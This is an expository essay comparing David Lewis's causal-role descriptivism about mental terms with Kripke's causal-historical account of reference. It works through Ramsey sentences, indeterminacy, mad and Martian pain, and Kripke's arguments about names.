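# How Mental Words Get Their Reference, on Lewis's Descriptivism and Kripke's Causal Account

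## What it takes for a mental word to pick something out

People explain what others do by naming states of mind, as when we say that a man left early because he believed the trains had stopped, or winced because he was in pain. "Belief", "desire" and "pain" look like words for something in the people they describe, as "fever" is, but nobody has ever pointed at a belief, and it is not obvious what connects the word to the state. Two American philosophers, David Lewis (1941–2001) and Saul Kripke (1940–2022), set the terms of the modern debate. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, held that a mental word names whichever state has the causes and effects that common sense describes. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, attacked the broader idea that words refer by way of descriptions in speakers' minds, and sketched an alternative in which a word keeps its reference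 as it passes from one speaker to the next. Later writers applied that alternative to "belief" and other mental words. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about creatures unlike us, including talking machines.

### Three questions about a kettle

Ben wants tea, so he switches on the kettle without looking inside. His daughter explains why he did this by saying, "He believes there is water in it." Ben himself would say, "There's water in the kettle." The kettle has a built-in language model, and it announces that there is water in the kettle.

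One question is what makes the daughter's word "believes" refer to the kind of state that Ben is in now and the man worried about trains was in. Another is what makes Ben's state a belief about water rather than about gin or about nothing. Philosophers call what a mental state is about, or what it represents as being so, its content. A third question is what makes the sound "water" refer to water, whether it comes from Ben or the kettle's loudspeaker.

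These questions are easy to confuse because a single sentence about Ben raises all of them. In a footnote, Lewis distinguished what the word "belief" names from the contents of beliefs. He held that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers. (A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is true or false.) He was answering a possible objection that there are as many states of belief as there are propositions to believe. Someone can know which magnitude "temperature" names without knowing what makes the kettle's temperature 80 degrees rather than 20. Similarly, a philosopher could settle what "belief" names without explaining why Ben's belief is about water.

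Lewis later gave each question its own theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* recounts, he had one account of what mental states are and another of their content, the second building on Donald Davidson's idea that we find out what people think by interpreting them as a whole. He had a third theory for public language. On his mature view, a population speaks a language when its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust in it, which means that they utter only sentences of the language that they believe to be true and take the sentences they hear to be generally true.

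The answers still depend on each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), the most popular approaches explain what words mean at least partly by what their users think or intend. Ben's word "water" would then refer because of Ben's thoughts, and we would still need to explain what gives those thoughts their content. Davidson concluded instead that belief and meaning must be explained together. When Ben sincerely says "There's water in the kettle", he does so partly because of what he means by the words and partly because of what he believes, and an observer who has only the utterance cannot work out either without the other. If words get their content from the mental states of whoever produces them, and the kettle has no such states, its words refer only if something else can supply their content, such as its makers' intentions or other people's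 past speech.

### What ties a word to a thing

All three are questions in metasemantics, the study of what makes a word or a mental state have the reference or content it has. Semantics describes which meanings the expressions of a language have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two with an anthropologist's interest in table manners. She might record which acts a community counts as rude, then ask what about the community puts those rules, and no others, in force. Similarly, it is a semantic fact that "water" refers to water, and metasemantics tries to explain why it does. Lewis warned in an earlier paper that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics".

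Descriptivism is a metasemantic theory on which a term refers to whatever best fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. If someone thinks of Benjamin Franklin as the inventor of bifocals and the first Postmaster General of the United States, they use the name to refer to whoever did those things. If it turned out that somebody else did them all, the name would refer to that person. Kripke thought this was plainly the wrong result for most names.

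On the causal-historical account, a term refers to what people first attached it to, and later speakers inherit that reference through a chain of use. Kripke called the first step a baptism, in which someone points at a thing or describes it and gives it a name. Others pick up the name, and each must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon" breaks the chain, even though his use of the name is causally connected to the emperor. Later speakers need to know very little about what they refer to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) notes that borrowers do not even have to remember the people they borrowed from, so someone with only false beliefs about Einstein can still refer to him. The same account covers words for natural kinds. People baptise a sample of yellow metal "gold",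 and the word then refers to whatever has the same inner structure as the sample, although for most of history nobody knew what that structure was.

Descriptions have a place in both accounts, but a description can either give the meaning of a term or only fix its reference, that is, settle what the term refers to. Kripke illustrates the difference with the metre. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick, S, at a certain time. This settles which length "one metre" refers to, but it doesn't make the term mean the same as "the length of S", since he can add, without contradicting himself, that S would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it at that moment. Once he has used the stick to pick out a length, he can talk about that length even when describing situations in which the stick has a different one.

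"One metre", used in this way, is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is another. In a possible situation where a London optician invented bifocals instead of Franklin, "Benjamin Franklin" still picks out Franklin, but "the inventor of bifocals", with its meaning unchanged, picks out the optician. The test applies our words, as we actually use them, to other possible situations, regardless of what the people in those situations would have called anybody. Terms other than names can also be rigid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* points out that "the successor of 2" is rigid, because three follows two in every possible situation.

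Whether a term is rigid is a separate question from how it got its reference. "Metre", for example, is rigid even though a description fixed its reference. Kripke reports that at one stage he had rejected descriptions as the meaning of names but had not yet questioned them as an account of how names get their reference. He later came to doubt that too. A descriptivist about "pain" can try to defend Kripke's earlier position, on which a description fixes what the term refers to without giving its meaning.

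For mental words, the relevant descriptions come from folk psychology, the shared and largely unspoken understanding of what causes mental states and what they cause. Everyone knows that injury tends to hurt, that people in pain wince and want it to stop, and that someone who wants tea and believes there is water in the kettle will tend to switch it on. Lewis includes in folk psychology only common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on. A mental state's causal role is the pattern of typical causes and effects that these platitudes assign to it. The state that actually has that role in a given creature, whatever its nature, is the role's occupant. In people, the occupant of the pain role is presumably some state of the nervous system.

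The word "causal" applies to different things in the two accounts, which has misled many readers. In Lewis's account, the causes and effects are those of the mental state, that is, what brings pain on and what it makes people do. In the causal-historical account, the causation runs from a thing to later uses of a word. One could therefore accept that pain has a rich causal role but deny that this role has anything to do with how "pain" got its reference. One could also combine the two accounts by using a description that mentions the word's causal history, as some defenders of Lewis have done.

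### When there is a fact about reference, and when there is not

Reference is determinate when the facts that fix it select one candidate. If those facts leave several candidates, and no further fact settles which is correct, reference is indeterminate. Several other conditions can be mistaken for indeterminacy.

Indeterminacy of reference is most commonly confused with ignorance. Nobody may know which neural state occupies the role of pain in people, but if exactly one does, then on Lewis's view "pain" has had a determinate reference all along. Kripke makes a similar point about the four-colour theorem, which was unproved when he lectured. People could say then that it might turn out true or might turn out false, but "might" expressed only their lack of knowledge. More research can remove ignorance, but it can't resolve indeterminacy, because the candidates would still fit equally well even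 if we knew every relevant fact.

Vagueness differs from indeterminacy. Suppose Ben filled the kettle this morning but half suspects that his daughter has emptied it. There may be no sharp answer to whether he still believes there is water in it. That would show that believing has borderline cases, not that "believes" is indeterminate between two separate kinds of state. Kripke allows that "gold" is vague to whatever extent "same kind" is vague, but adds that this seldom matters in practice. The border between vagueness and indeterminacy is not clean, however. On a common view, a vague word is indeterminate among many precise meanings that differ only slightly, which makes vagueness the mildest form of indeterminacy.

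On Lewis's account, a mental word fails to refer if nothing fills its role. He compares such a word to "the moon of Venus", which names nothing but still has a meaning, since we know what it would name if Venus had a moon. Small errors in folk psychology do not cause this failure, because the words name the states that come nearest to fitting its platitudes, provided they come near enough. The words also fail to refer if two sets of states fit equally well, just as "the moon of Mars" names neither Phobos nor Deimos.

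That last ruling is optional. We could instead say that the word refers indeterminately to both candidates, which seems more natural for many purposes. Kripke leaves a similar choice open in a parallel case. If the original samples of gold had turned out to consist of two quite different substances, he says, we might have declared that there are two kinds of gold, or we might have dropped the word. One philosopher may report a failure of reference where another reports indeterminacy, without their disagreeing about anything in the brain.

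How much indeterminacy matters depends on how different the candidates are. Suppose that two overlapping neural states in Ben, one slightly broader than the other, fit the role of belief equally well. This would be moderate indeterminacy, because the candidates are few and similar, and nearly everything his daughter says about what he believes is true on either choice. The causal-historical account faces a similar problem. The sample that people first called "water" was also a sample of liquid and of colourless liquid, and causal contact with it does not by itself show which of these they named. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether they named the stuff as water or as liquid.

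In radical indeterminacy, the candidates for what a word refers to have nothing to do with one another. The best-known argument for it comes from Hilary Putnam, who aimed to show that very many different assignments of reference to our words would make everything we say true. A simple version starts with the ordinary interpretation of English and swaps two objects throughout, the kettle and the Eiffel Tower, so that "the kettle" refers to the Eiffel Tower. To compensate, "contains water" now applies to the Tower exactly if the kettle contains water, to the kettle exactly if the Tower does, and to everything else as before. "The kettle contains water" is then true in exactly the same cases as before.

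The trick works with any one-to-one reshuffling p of all the objects there are. Each name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate now applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. The new referent of a name therefore satisfies a predicate exactly when the old one did, so every sentence built from names and predicates with the usual logical words keeps its truth value. If only the truth of what we say fixed reference, there would be no fact about whether Ben was talking about his kettle or about a tower in Paris. Lewis concluded that something besides truth must help to fix reference, as do most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

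A parallel reshuffling could leave the contents of Ben's beliefs undetermined, but it affects the word "belief" less directly. Lewis defines mental words using others we already understand, such as words for stimuli, bodily movements and causing. As long as those words keep their ordinary reference, "belief" can name only a state with the right causes and effects, which rules out the Eiffel Tower. If their reference is undetermined, so is the reference of "belief". But it could be a fact that Ben has beliefs without there being any fact about whether they concern water or something else. And the kettle's word "water" may refer to water without the kettle believing anything.

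### Where Kripke stopped

Kripke did not propose causal chains as a rival to Lewis's causal roles for explaining how "belief" and "pain" refer. He was cautious even about names, where he claimed to offer a better picture than the descriptivists had but said that he might not have presented a theory at all. When he sums up which general terms behave like names, he lists words for species and substances ("cat", "tiger", "gold", "water") and for natural phenomena ("heat", "light", "sound", "lightning"), but not "belief".

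Kripke discusses "pain" at length and takes it to be rigid, but his explanation of how we pick pain out involves no sample and no chain of speakers. He writes that we pick it out "by its immediate phenomenological quality", that is, by how it feels. A causal theory of how "pain" got its reference would require an answer to whether words for sensations could have entered the language without some link to outward signs such as behaviour. Kripke remarks in a footnote that this question is independent of any view he argues for.

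The comparison therefore involves Lewis, Kripke, and the philosophers who extended Kripke's picture to mental words. On the extended view, "belief" refers to the kind of state to which people originally attached the word, even if much of what they have since said about that state is false. This extension needs its own defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that causal theories look least natural for words whose content is remote from anything we perceive, because no act of baptism readily comes to mind, and "belief" seems a fair example. Kripke's case against descriptivism about "Franklin" and "gold" would stand even if this difficulty defeated the extension. But accepting that case does not by itself give anyone a reason to think that a chain of use, rather than a causal role, connects "belief" with anything in Ben.

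## Lewis on mental terms as names for the occupants of causal roles

Lewis (1966), in *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, begins his case for causal roles with a bicycle's combination lock. Most cyclists know only that the lock typically becomes unlocked because someone has set the combination, and that its being unlocked typically makes it open at a gentle pull. Inside the lock is a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which allows a gentle pull to open the lock. So for locks of this kind, being unlocked is having the slots aligned. We don't have to decide whether to identify the two states, because the alignment has the causal role we meant by "unlocked".

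Lewis thought that experiences work in the same way. A state is pain because of its causal role. Someone who thinks that experiences are nonphysical, such as pulses of ectoplasm, could accept this. But it rules out epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no physical effects, since wincing is a physical event and one of pain's typical effects. To conclude that pain is physical, Lewis added a second premise, that physical events have only physical explanations. If pain helps to explain wincing, it must be physical, and he could think of no serious candidates except states of the nervous system.

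Lewis took the link between pain and behaviour from the behaviourists, who held that being in pain is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. But for Lewis, pain is a real state that causes the behaviour. Because its role covers only typical causes and effects, he could allow for a perfect actor who only ever pretends to be in pain, and for a total paralytic who can never show the pain he has.

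Lewis also allowed an experience's causal role to be described partly in terms of other experiences. Pain frightens people, for example, so fear belongs in the description of what pain does. But if we need "fear" to define "pain" and "pain" to define "fear", it is not obvious that we have defined either. Lewis's later papers solve this problem with a general method for defining the new words in any theory.

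### The detective and the new names

Lewis explained the method in 1972 with a story about a country-house murder. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Y and Z met last week in a bar in Reading, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X handed Z the lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these three names and the detective never explains them, but by the end everyone understands them. Suppose the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. The listeners must then conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, because the detective used the names for whoever played the three parts.

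Lewis calls "X", "Y" and "Z" T-terms because a theory introduces them. All the other words in the story are O-terms, the old words that the audience already understood. O-terms don't have to describe anything observable. They include "conspired", "because" and any mathematical terms the detective needs to work out the path of a bullet. T-terms can name ordinary things. For example, X turns out to be a house guest.

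Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, had already set out the method in full. First, write the whole theory as one long sentence, with all its new terms as names. (We can turn "is in pain" into "is in the state pain", so this loses nothing.) The result is the postulate:

T[t]

Here t stands for the list of new names, t₁ to tₙ. In words, the things named t₁ to tₙ are related to each other, and to things we could already talk about, in the ways the theory describes. Replacing each new name with a variable gives the formula T[x]. Any list of things of which this formula is true is a realization of the theory. Plum, Peacock and Mustard are a realization of the detective's story.

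The second step produces the Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey:

∃x T[x]

In words, at least one list of things realizes the theory. The Ramsey sentence contains none of the new names, but it implies everything in the old vocabulary that the postulate implies. The detective could have begun "There are three people such that..." and explained the murder just as well without giving anybody a name.

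Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, dealt with the names separately, in what Lewis calls the Carnap sentence:

∃x T[x] → T[t]

In words, if anything realizes the theory, then the things named t₁ to tₙ do. Someone can accept this while thinking the theory false, because it concerns only what the names refer to. The Ramsey sentence and the Carnap sentence together are equivalent to the postulate, so Carnap divided the theory into a claim about the world and a claim about meaning.

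Lewis agreed with Carnap about theories that have exactly one realization, but not about the rest. If a theory has no realization, the Carnap sentence leaves open what its terms name, whereas we say flatly that there is no such thing as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. If a theory has several realizations, the Carnap sentence implies that the terms name the members of one of them, without settling which. Lewis therefore replaced it with two conditionals, the first of which is the modified Carnap sentence:

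∃!x T[x] → T[t]

¬∃!x T[x] → t₁ to tₙ name nothing

In words, if exactly one list realizes the theory, the new names apply to the members of that list, and otherwise they apply to nothing. The two conditionals together are equivalent to a definition:

t = ℩x T[x]

The symbol ℩ means "the", as in "the moon of the Earth". In words, t₁ to tₙ are, in order, the members of the only list that realizes the theory. The right-hand side contains no new terms, so anyone who understood the old terms can understand the new ones.

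Lewis defended the demand for a single realization by arguing that scientists seem to hope for one and have no reason not to. He also regarded it as a hypothesis about how people use words, which one could test by finding out what they would say on learning that two lists fit a theory equally well. He expected them to call the theory false, which would support him, rather than true, which would support Carnap, but he reported no test. He also replied to John Winnie, a philosopher who had published a proof that no theory can have just one realization. Lewis's reply was that Winnie had let old words such as "bigger than" change their meaning when applied to unobserved things. Swapping the kettle with the Eiffel Tower depends on a similar freedom to reinterpret words, which Lewis's definition does not allow because the O-terms keep their existing meanings.

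### Pain and fear in an imaginary animal

Suppose that folk psychology had only two mental words, "pain" and "fear", and three platitudes, which people apply to some small animal:

1. Injury typically causes pain.
2. Pain typically causes wincing and fear.
3. Fear typically causes trembling.

The old words are "injury", "wincing", "trembling" and "typically causes". To form T[x, y], join the three platitudes with "and", then write x for "pain" and y for "fear":

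Injury typically causes x, x typically causes wincing and y, and y typically causes trembling.

The Ramsey sentence is "There are states x and y such that injury typically causes x", and so on to the end. The definitions are:

pain = ℩x ∃y ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] ↔ (u = x and v = y))

fear = ℩y ∃x ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] ↔ (u = x and v = y))

In words, pain is the first member, and fear the second, of the only pair of states that fits the three platitudes. Neither word appears on the right-hand side of either definition, so the definitions are not circular.

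A physiologist now opens up the animal and finds three internal states. (Only direct effects count here, to keep the case simple.) Injury causes state A. State A causes wincing and state B, and state B causes trembling. State C occurs when the animal's stomach is empty and causes it to look for food. Only the pair of A and B fits all three platitudes, so pain is A and fear is B.

Next, suppose people had believed something false about fear, and the third platitude was "Fear typically turns the hair white". State B does nothing to the animal's hair, so no pair of states fits all the platitudes. If we applied the definition strictly, neither word would name anything, and "pain" would lose its reference because of a mistake about fear. But A and B still fit the first two platitudes, and no other pair fits more than one. Lewis calls such a pair a near-realization, and because it is the nearest,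 "pain" still names A and "fear" still names B.

We can get the same result by weakening the theory. Instead of requiring all three platitudes to be true, require only that at least two are:

(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3)

Lewis recommends this form for folk psychology and calls it a cluster. It is a long "or" sentence, each part of which joins most of the platitudes, so a few can be false without depriving the words of their reference. But as Lewis noted in 1970, a weaker theory runs less risk of having no realization and more risk of having several. If the animal's states had to fit only one of the three platitudes, A and C would qualify along with A and B, and nothing would prevent "fear" from naming hunger.

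Double occupation occurs if the original platitudes hold and the animal has a fourth state, D, which works just like A. Injury causes D as well, and D causes wincing and B. There are then two realizations, A with B and D with B. The 1970 definition requires a unique pair, so "pain" names nothing, and neither does "fear", even though B is the second member of both pairs. Lewis accepted the same consequence in the murder story. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fitted it but so did Green, Peacock and Scarlet, he was inclined to say that "Y" would name nobody. That seems too strict, since the listeners could reasonably arrest Peacock.

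### Common sense treated as a theory

To apply the method to real mental words, Lewis asks us to collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and movements cause one another. A typical one is that someone who has certain mental states and receives certain stimuli will tend to go into certain further states and move in certain ways. He adds platitudes that classify states, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. Mental words such as "pain" and "belief" are the T-terms, and the O-terms are words for stimuli, bodily responses and causal relations.

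Lewis restricted the collection to common knowledge because he thought that the meanings of our words are common knowledge, so whatever gives words their meanings must be too. A discovery about nerve fibres is therefore not part of the definition of "pain", even if every neurologist knows about it. The definition specifies only a causal role, so physiologists can still discover what occupies it.

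Some platitudes might matter more than others. Many philosophers have thought that nobody can believe he is in pain without being in pain. Lewis showed how his definition could allow for this, without committing himself to it. We could leave that platitude out of the cluster but count no set of states as even a near-realization unless it fits the platitude perfectly. Oddly, if the state that usually serves as the belief that one is in pain ever occurred in someone without the state that usually serves as pain, he would then have no mental states at all, because his states would no longer realize folk psychology.

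An obvious objection to Lewis's approach is that nobody ever proposed folk psychology as a theory. Lewis agreed that nobody had. He asked us to imagine ancestors who talked only about outward things until some genius explained their behaviour by inventing inner states and naming them. He took this story from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and called it a myth, but he thought it might be a "good myth", meaning that our mental words mean just what they would have meant if the story were true.

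Lewis had little evidence for this, as he more or less admitted. He had not tested the hypothesis, and offered only the fact that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible, at least in a weakened form. If the myth is good, we should expect this, because it would be true by definition that either pain doesn't exist or most of our platitudes about it are true. He detected "a strong odor of analyticity" about the platitudes, meaning that they seem true simply because of what the words mean. But his evidence doesn't rule out that they seem undeniable because everyone has seen them confirmed thousands of times, or because we use them to fix the reference of "pain" without their being part of its meaning.

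A further difficulty, which Lewis considered in 1970, is what happens to a T-term after scientists revise the theory that introduced it. If we always define the term by the latest version, its meaning keeps changing without anybody noticing. If we stick to the first version, a historian of physics may know more about what "electron" means than a working physicist does. Lewis compared this second option to the causal account of names, which philosophers had recently defended. He chose neither and hoped that the truth was somewhere in between. But the second option is hard to apply to "pain", because by Lewis's own account there was no first version of the theory. His definition of "pain" depends on what people who use the word now have in common.

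### Deducing that pain is a neural state

On the usual view of scientific identifications, researchers find that two things always go together and then suppose that they are one thing, because this makes for a simpler theory. The identity is an extra hypothesis. Lewis argued that we can deduce it instead:

By definition, pain is whichever state has the pain role.

Physiologists find that a certain neural state, N, has that role.

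Therefore, pain is N.

His 1970 paper has a more down-to-earth example. Biologists propose that certain cells secrete a hormone that regulates a certain chemical reaction, though they have no idea what the hormone is made of. Years later, chemists find that a substance with a particular formula does all this. To conclude that the hormone is that substance, they also have to know that nothing else does the same job, for instance because the gland secretes nothing else. Lewis writes the complete premise as:

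∀x (T[x] ↔ x = r)

In words, the things listed in r realize the theory, and no others do. A biologist who accepts this premise and the definition of the hormone must accept the identity to be consistent. If the chemists have not ruled out other substances, someone has to assume that no other substance fits, and Lewis conceded that this may often happen. A biologist who already accepts the hormone theory, and so accepts that it has just one realization, needs to learn only that this substance fits.

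The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first premise is a claim about what "pain" means, so physiology cannot establish it. Someone who thinks the word stands for a certain feeling, whatever that feeling causes, can accept every finding about neurons and still reject the conclusion. Lewis also takes the identity to be contingent, because another state might have had the role, and "pain" would then have named that state. Kripke denies that such an identity can be contingent.

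The definition doesn't require the occupant to be neural. It could be a pattern of currents on a silicon chip or even, as Lewis wrote in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), "the jangling of an enormous assemblage of beer cans". We rule these out in our own case because we know roughly what is inside people's heads.

### Mad pain and Martian pain

If different states can have the same role, pain may be one state in us and another in someone else. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), Lewis described a Martian who reacts to injury much as we do, but with cavities in his feet inflating instead of nerves firing. He also described a madman, a human who is in the same neural state as we are when we feel pain. In him, exercise causes this state, which makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish for it to stop.

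Lewis thought that the madman and the Martian might both be in pain. But the Martian is never in pain if pain is simply a certain neural state, and the madman is not in pain if being in pain is having a state that plays the pain role in oneself. Lewis combined the two ideas in a definition that *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (Alward 2004) sets out and criticises. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the typical causes and effects of pain whenever a member is in it. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him. The madman is in pain because his state is the one that plays the pain role in human beings generally.

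The identities we deduce must therefore mention a kind. Pain in humans is a neural state and pain in Martians is inflation of the foot cavities, just as being unlocked was alignment of the slots "for these locks". Lewis later gave the general form as M-in-K = P, where M is a mental state and K is a kind of creature in which physical state P has M's role. He warned against dividing creatures into too many kinds. Suppose two calculators have the same design, but a switch determines whether each stores the number to carry in register A or register B. Even when the switches are in different positions, one description covers both machines, because in each a state of the register that the switch has selected does the carrying. The same might be true of people who do some kind of thinking on different sides of the brain.

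Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the appropriate population: it should be ours, it should include the individual, the individual should be typical of it, and it should be a natural kind. These can conflict, as in the case of a mad Martian, whose feet inflate like other Martians' but without the usual causes and effects.

| Individual | Candidate population | Ours | He belongs to it | He is typical of it | Natural kind |
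|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martian | Humans | yes | no | no | yes |
| Martian | Martians | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Madman | Humans | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Madman | Humans wired like him | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mad Martian | Humans | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mad Martian | Martians | no | yes | no | yes |
| Mad Martian | Martians wired like him | no | yes | yes | no |

Alward counts the considerations that favour each population. This gives the results Lewis wanted for the Martian and the madman. For the mad Martian, however, three candidate populations have two considerations each, so counting does not settle which population is his or whether he is in pain. But Lewis never proposed counting. He said that the mad Martian is in pain if his belonging to a population and its being a natural kind together outweigh either of the other considerations alone.

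Alward's better objection is that no fixed weighting of Lewis's four considerations works in every case. An intelligent robot should be classed with robots of similar design, which are not a natural kind, and this requires being typical to outweigh being one of us. But suppose humans belong to a larger genus, and in most of its members the madman's neural state plays the same causal role as it does in him. We could then class him with humans only if being one of us outweighed being typical. Lewis could reasonably answer that if most of the genus were like the madman, it would no longer be clear that he is in pain. But this means that the four considerations will sometimes not settle whether someone is in pain.

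The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a stranger consequence in his blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). All four considerations concern an individual's relations to others, whereas we might have thought that whether someone is in pain depends only on what is going on inside him. Suppose a man is in a state that plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in him and a few others. Lewis's theory implies that he is in pain. If somebody then killed everyone except him and those few others, he would become typical of his population and his pain would turn into hunger, although nothing inside him had changed.

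Lewis accepted this dependence on others. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) extended it to beliefs and desires, and criticised his own earlier work for being "unduly individualistic". Readers who find it incredible can instead define pain by the role that a state has in the individual himself. They would give up the claim that the madman is in pain, but could still use the Ramsey sentence and the definition exactly as before.

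Another objection is that a causal account of pain leaves out how pain feels. Lewis replied at the end of the 1980 paper that pain is a feeling, and that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. A theory of which states are pain is therefore already a theory of which states feel painful. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, published with the reprinted paper (Lewis 1983), he considered someone who has never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread, and who cannot learn what it tastes like from any amount of science. Lewis agreed that tasting it would teach them what it is like, but held that they would gain abilities rather than information. They could now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want more Vegemite ice cream. These replies show that his position is consistent, but they have little force against someone with independent reasons to think that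 a state's causes, effects and physical nature do not settle whether it is pain. Lewis acknowledged that such a person could disagree.

### Changes by 1994

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis still defined a mental state as the occupant of a role, but he no longer thought that we could find the role by gathering platitudes. He now held that folk psychology is common knowledge in the way that grammar is. We can tell whether an explanation of someone's behaviour fits its principles, as we can tell whether a sentence is grammatical, but we cannot list the principles. So he offered "not analyses, but a recipe for analyses". This protects him from critics who find exceptions to particular platitudes, since the platitudes were only rough reports of what we know. It also makes his claim harder to check, because nobody can write out the definition that supposedly gives "pain" its meaning.

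Lewis's method works only if the old vocabulary can describe behaviour without mental words, and most of our descriptions fail this test. "She kicked the ball to her teammate" implies a good deal about what she wanted and believed. Giving the angle of her knee and the speed of her foot would avoid this, but common sense includes no such measurements. Lewis suggested describing her movement by what it would have achieved in suitable surroundings. On flat ground, with a ball and a teammate in the right places, it would have sent the ball to the teammate. Ordinary people would never volunteer this description, but they can see that it is correct, and it would be equally true of a mindless machine that made the same movement.

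Stimuli raise a similar problem, because folk psychology connects the sensation of red with red things, and we may be unable to explain what red is without mentioning the sensation. Lewis defined the colour and the sensation together, as the pair of things that fits what everyone knows about both. The toy example treated pain and fear in the same way.

In 1972 Lewis mentioned near-realization as a complication but set it aside. By 1994 he readily granted that nothing fits folk psychology perfectly, and he let a mental word apply to any state that fits well enough. Speakers have never decided how well is well enough, so there will be borderline cases. One of his examples comes from the phlogiston theory, whose supporters called a certain gas "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen, but since there is no phlogiston, Lewis thought it indeterminate whether their term referred to oxygen or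 to nothing. He believed that folk psychology was much closer to the truth than the phlogiston theory.

Lewis also changed his mind about double occupation. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, he now thought that a word whose role has two occupants might, "sometimes or always", be ambiguous between them instead of naming nothing. This gives a more sensible result for the animal with the extra state. "Pain" is ambiguous between A and D, but "fear" can still name B, which occupies the role of fear in both realizations. And "injury typically causes pain" is true whichever of the two states we take "pain" to name.

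## Kripke on names, natural kinds and the difference between "heat" and "pain"

Lewis still held in 1994 that a mental word names a state only if the state fits folk psychology well enough. Kripke had argued in lectures at Princeton in January 1970 that people's names don't require such a fit, because a speaker can use a name to refer to someone who fits few or none of the descriptions the speaker associates with it.

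Kripke argued against a flexible form of descriptivism associated with Peter Strawson and John Searle. On this view, a speaker associates a name with the cluster of properties he believes its bearer to have. The name refers to the one thing that has most of them, or to nothing if there is no such thing. Some properties can count for more than others, and Kripke compares them to shareholders voting with different amounts of stock. The view also holds that the speaker knows a priori, without any investigation, that the bearer has most of the properties if it exists. A stronger version adds that this is a necessary truth, because the cluster gives the name's meaning. Lewis's cluster of platitudes works in much the same way, but it defines many words at once and draws on what everybody knows instead of what one speaker believes.

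### Three arguments about names

A set of lecture notes, *Kripke’s Naming and Necessity* (2011), divides the case against this theory into a modal, a semantic and an epistemic argument. The modal argument concerns what might have happened:

1. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", it would be a necessary truth that Aristotle, if he existed, taught Alexander.
2. This is not a necessary truth, because Aristotle might never have gone into teaching.
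3. Therefore "Aristotle" does not mean "the teacher of Alexander".

Searle accepted this much, but held that Aristotle must have had at least one of the properties that people commonly attribute to him. Kripke replied that Aristotle might have had none of them, except perhaps something like the period he lived in. Similarly, Hitler might have spent his whole life quietly in Linz and would still have been Hitler.

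A descriptivist could object that "The teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" also has a true reading, in which we first use the description to pick out a man and then ask what might have happened to him. Perhaps names are descriptions that we always read in this way. Kripke answered with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs", which contains no "might" and so can't be read in two ways. In a situation where someone else was the last great philosopher of antiquity, the sentence is true if Aristotle liked dogs. If we replace "Aristotle" with "the last great philosopher of antiquity", it is true if the other man liked dogs.

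The modal argument does not rule out descriptions that are themselves rigid. Kripke mentions a device, due to the philosopher David Kaplan, that turns a description into a rigid term for whatever actually satisfies it. The argument also leaves open the idea that a description fixes a name's reference without giving its meaning, so Kripke needed his other two arguments to attack that idea.

According to descriptivism, descriptions settle what a name refers to, so anyone who refers to a person by name must have descriptions that fit that person better than anybody else. Kripke's semantic argument is that speakers often refer to people by name without having any such descriptions, so something else must settle the reference.

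The second premise rests on examples, some of which involve speakers who know too little about a person to single him out. An ordinary person asked who Richard Feynman is might say "a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, but Kripke thinks the speaker still refers to Feynman when using the name. Similarly, most people who have heard of Cicero know only that he was a famous Roman orator, and they don't assume he was the only one.

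Other speakers associate a name with a description that fits someone else. Many people know just one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms we could write down is enough to prove every truth about numbers). Kripke asks us to imagine that a man called Schmidt really proved the theorem and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The cluster theory implies that, in this case, these people have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel", but Kripke replies, "We simply are not."

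The description may also fit nobody. Biblical scholars generally think that Jonah was a real prophet, although almost everything in the Bible's story about him is legend. They don't conclude from this that "Jonah" refers to nobody.

Kripke also gave a real-life example, which may be more convincing to someone who does not share the intuition about Gödel. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. On the cluster theory, "Peano discovered the axioms" would be trivially true when these people say it. In fact it is a mistake, and people take it back when they learn about Dedekind. This is hard to explain unless they were talking about Peano all along.

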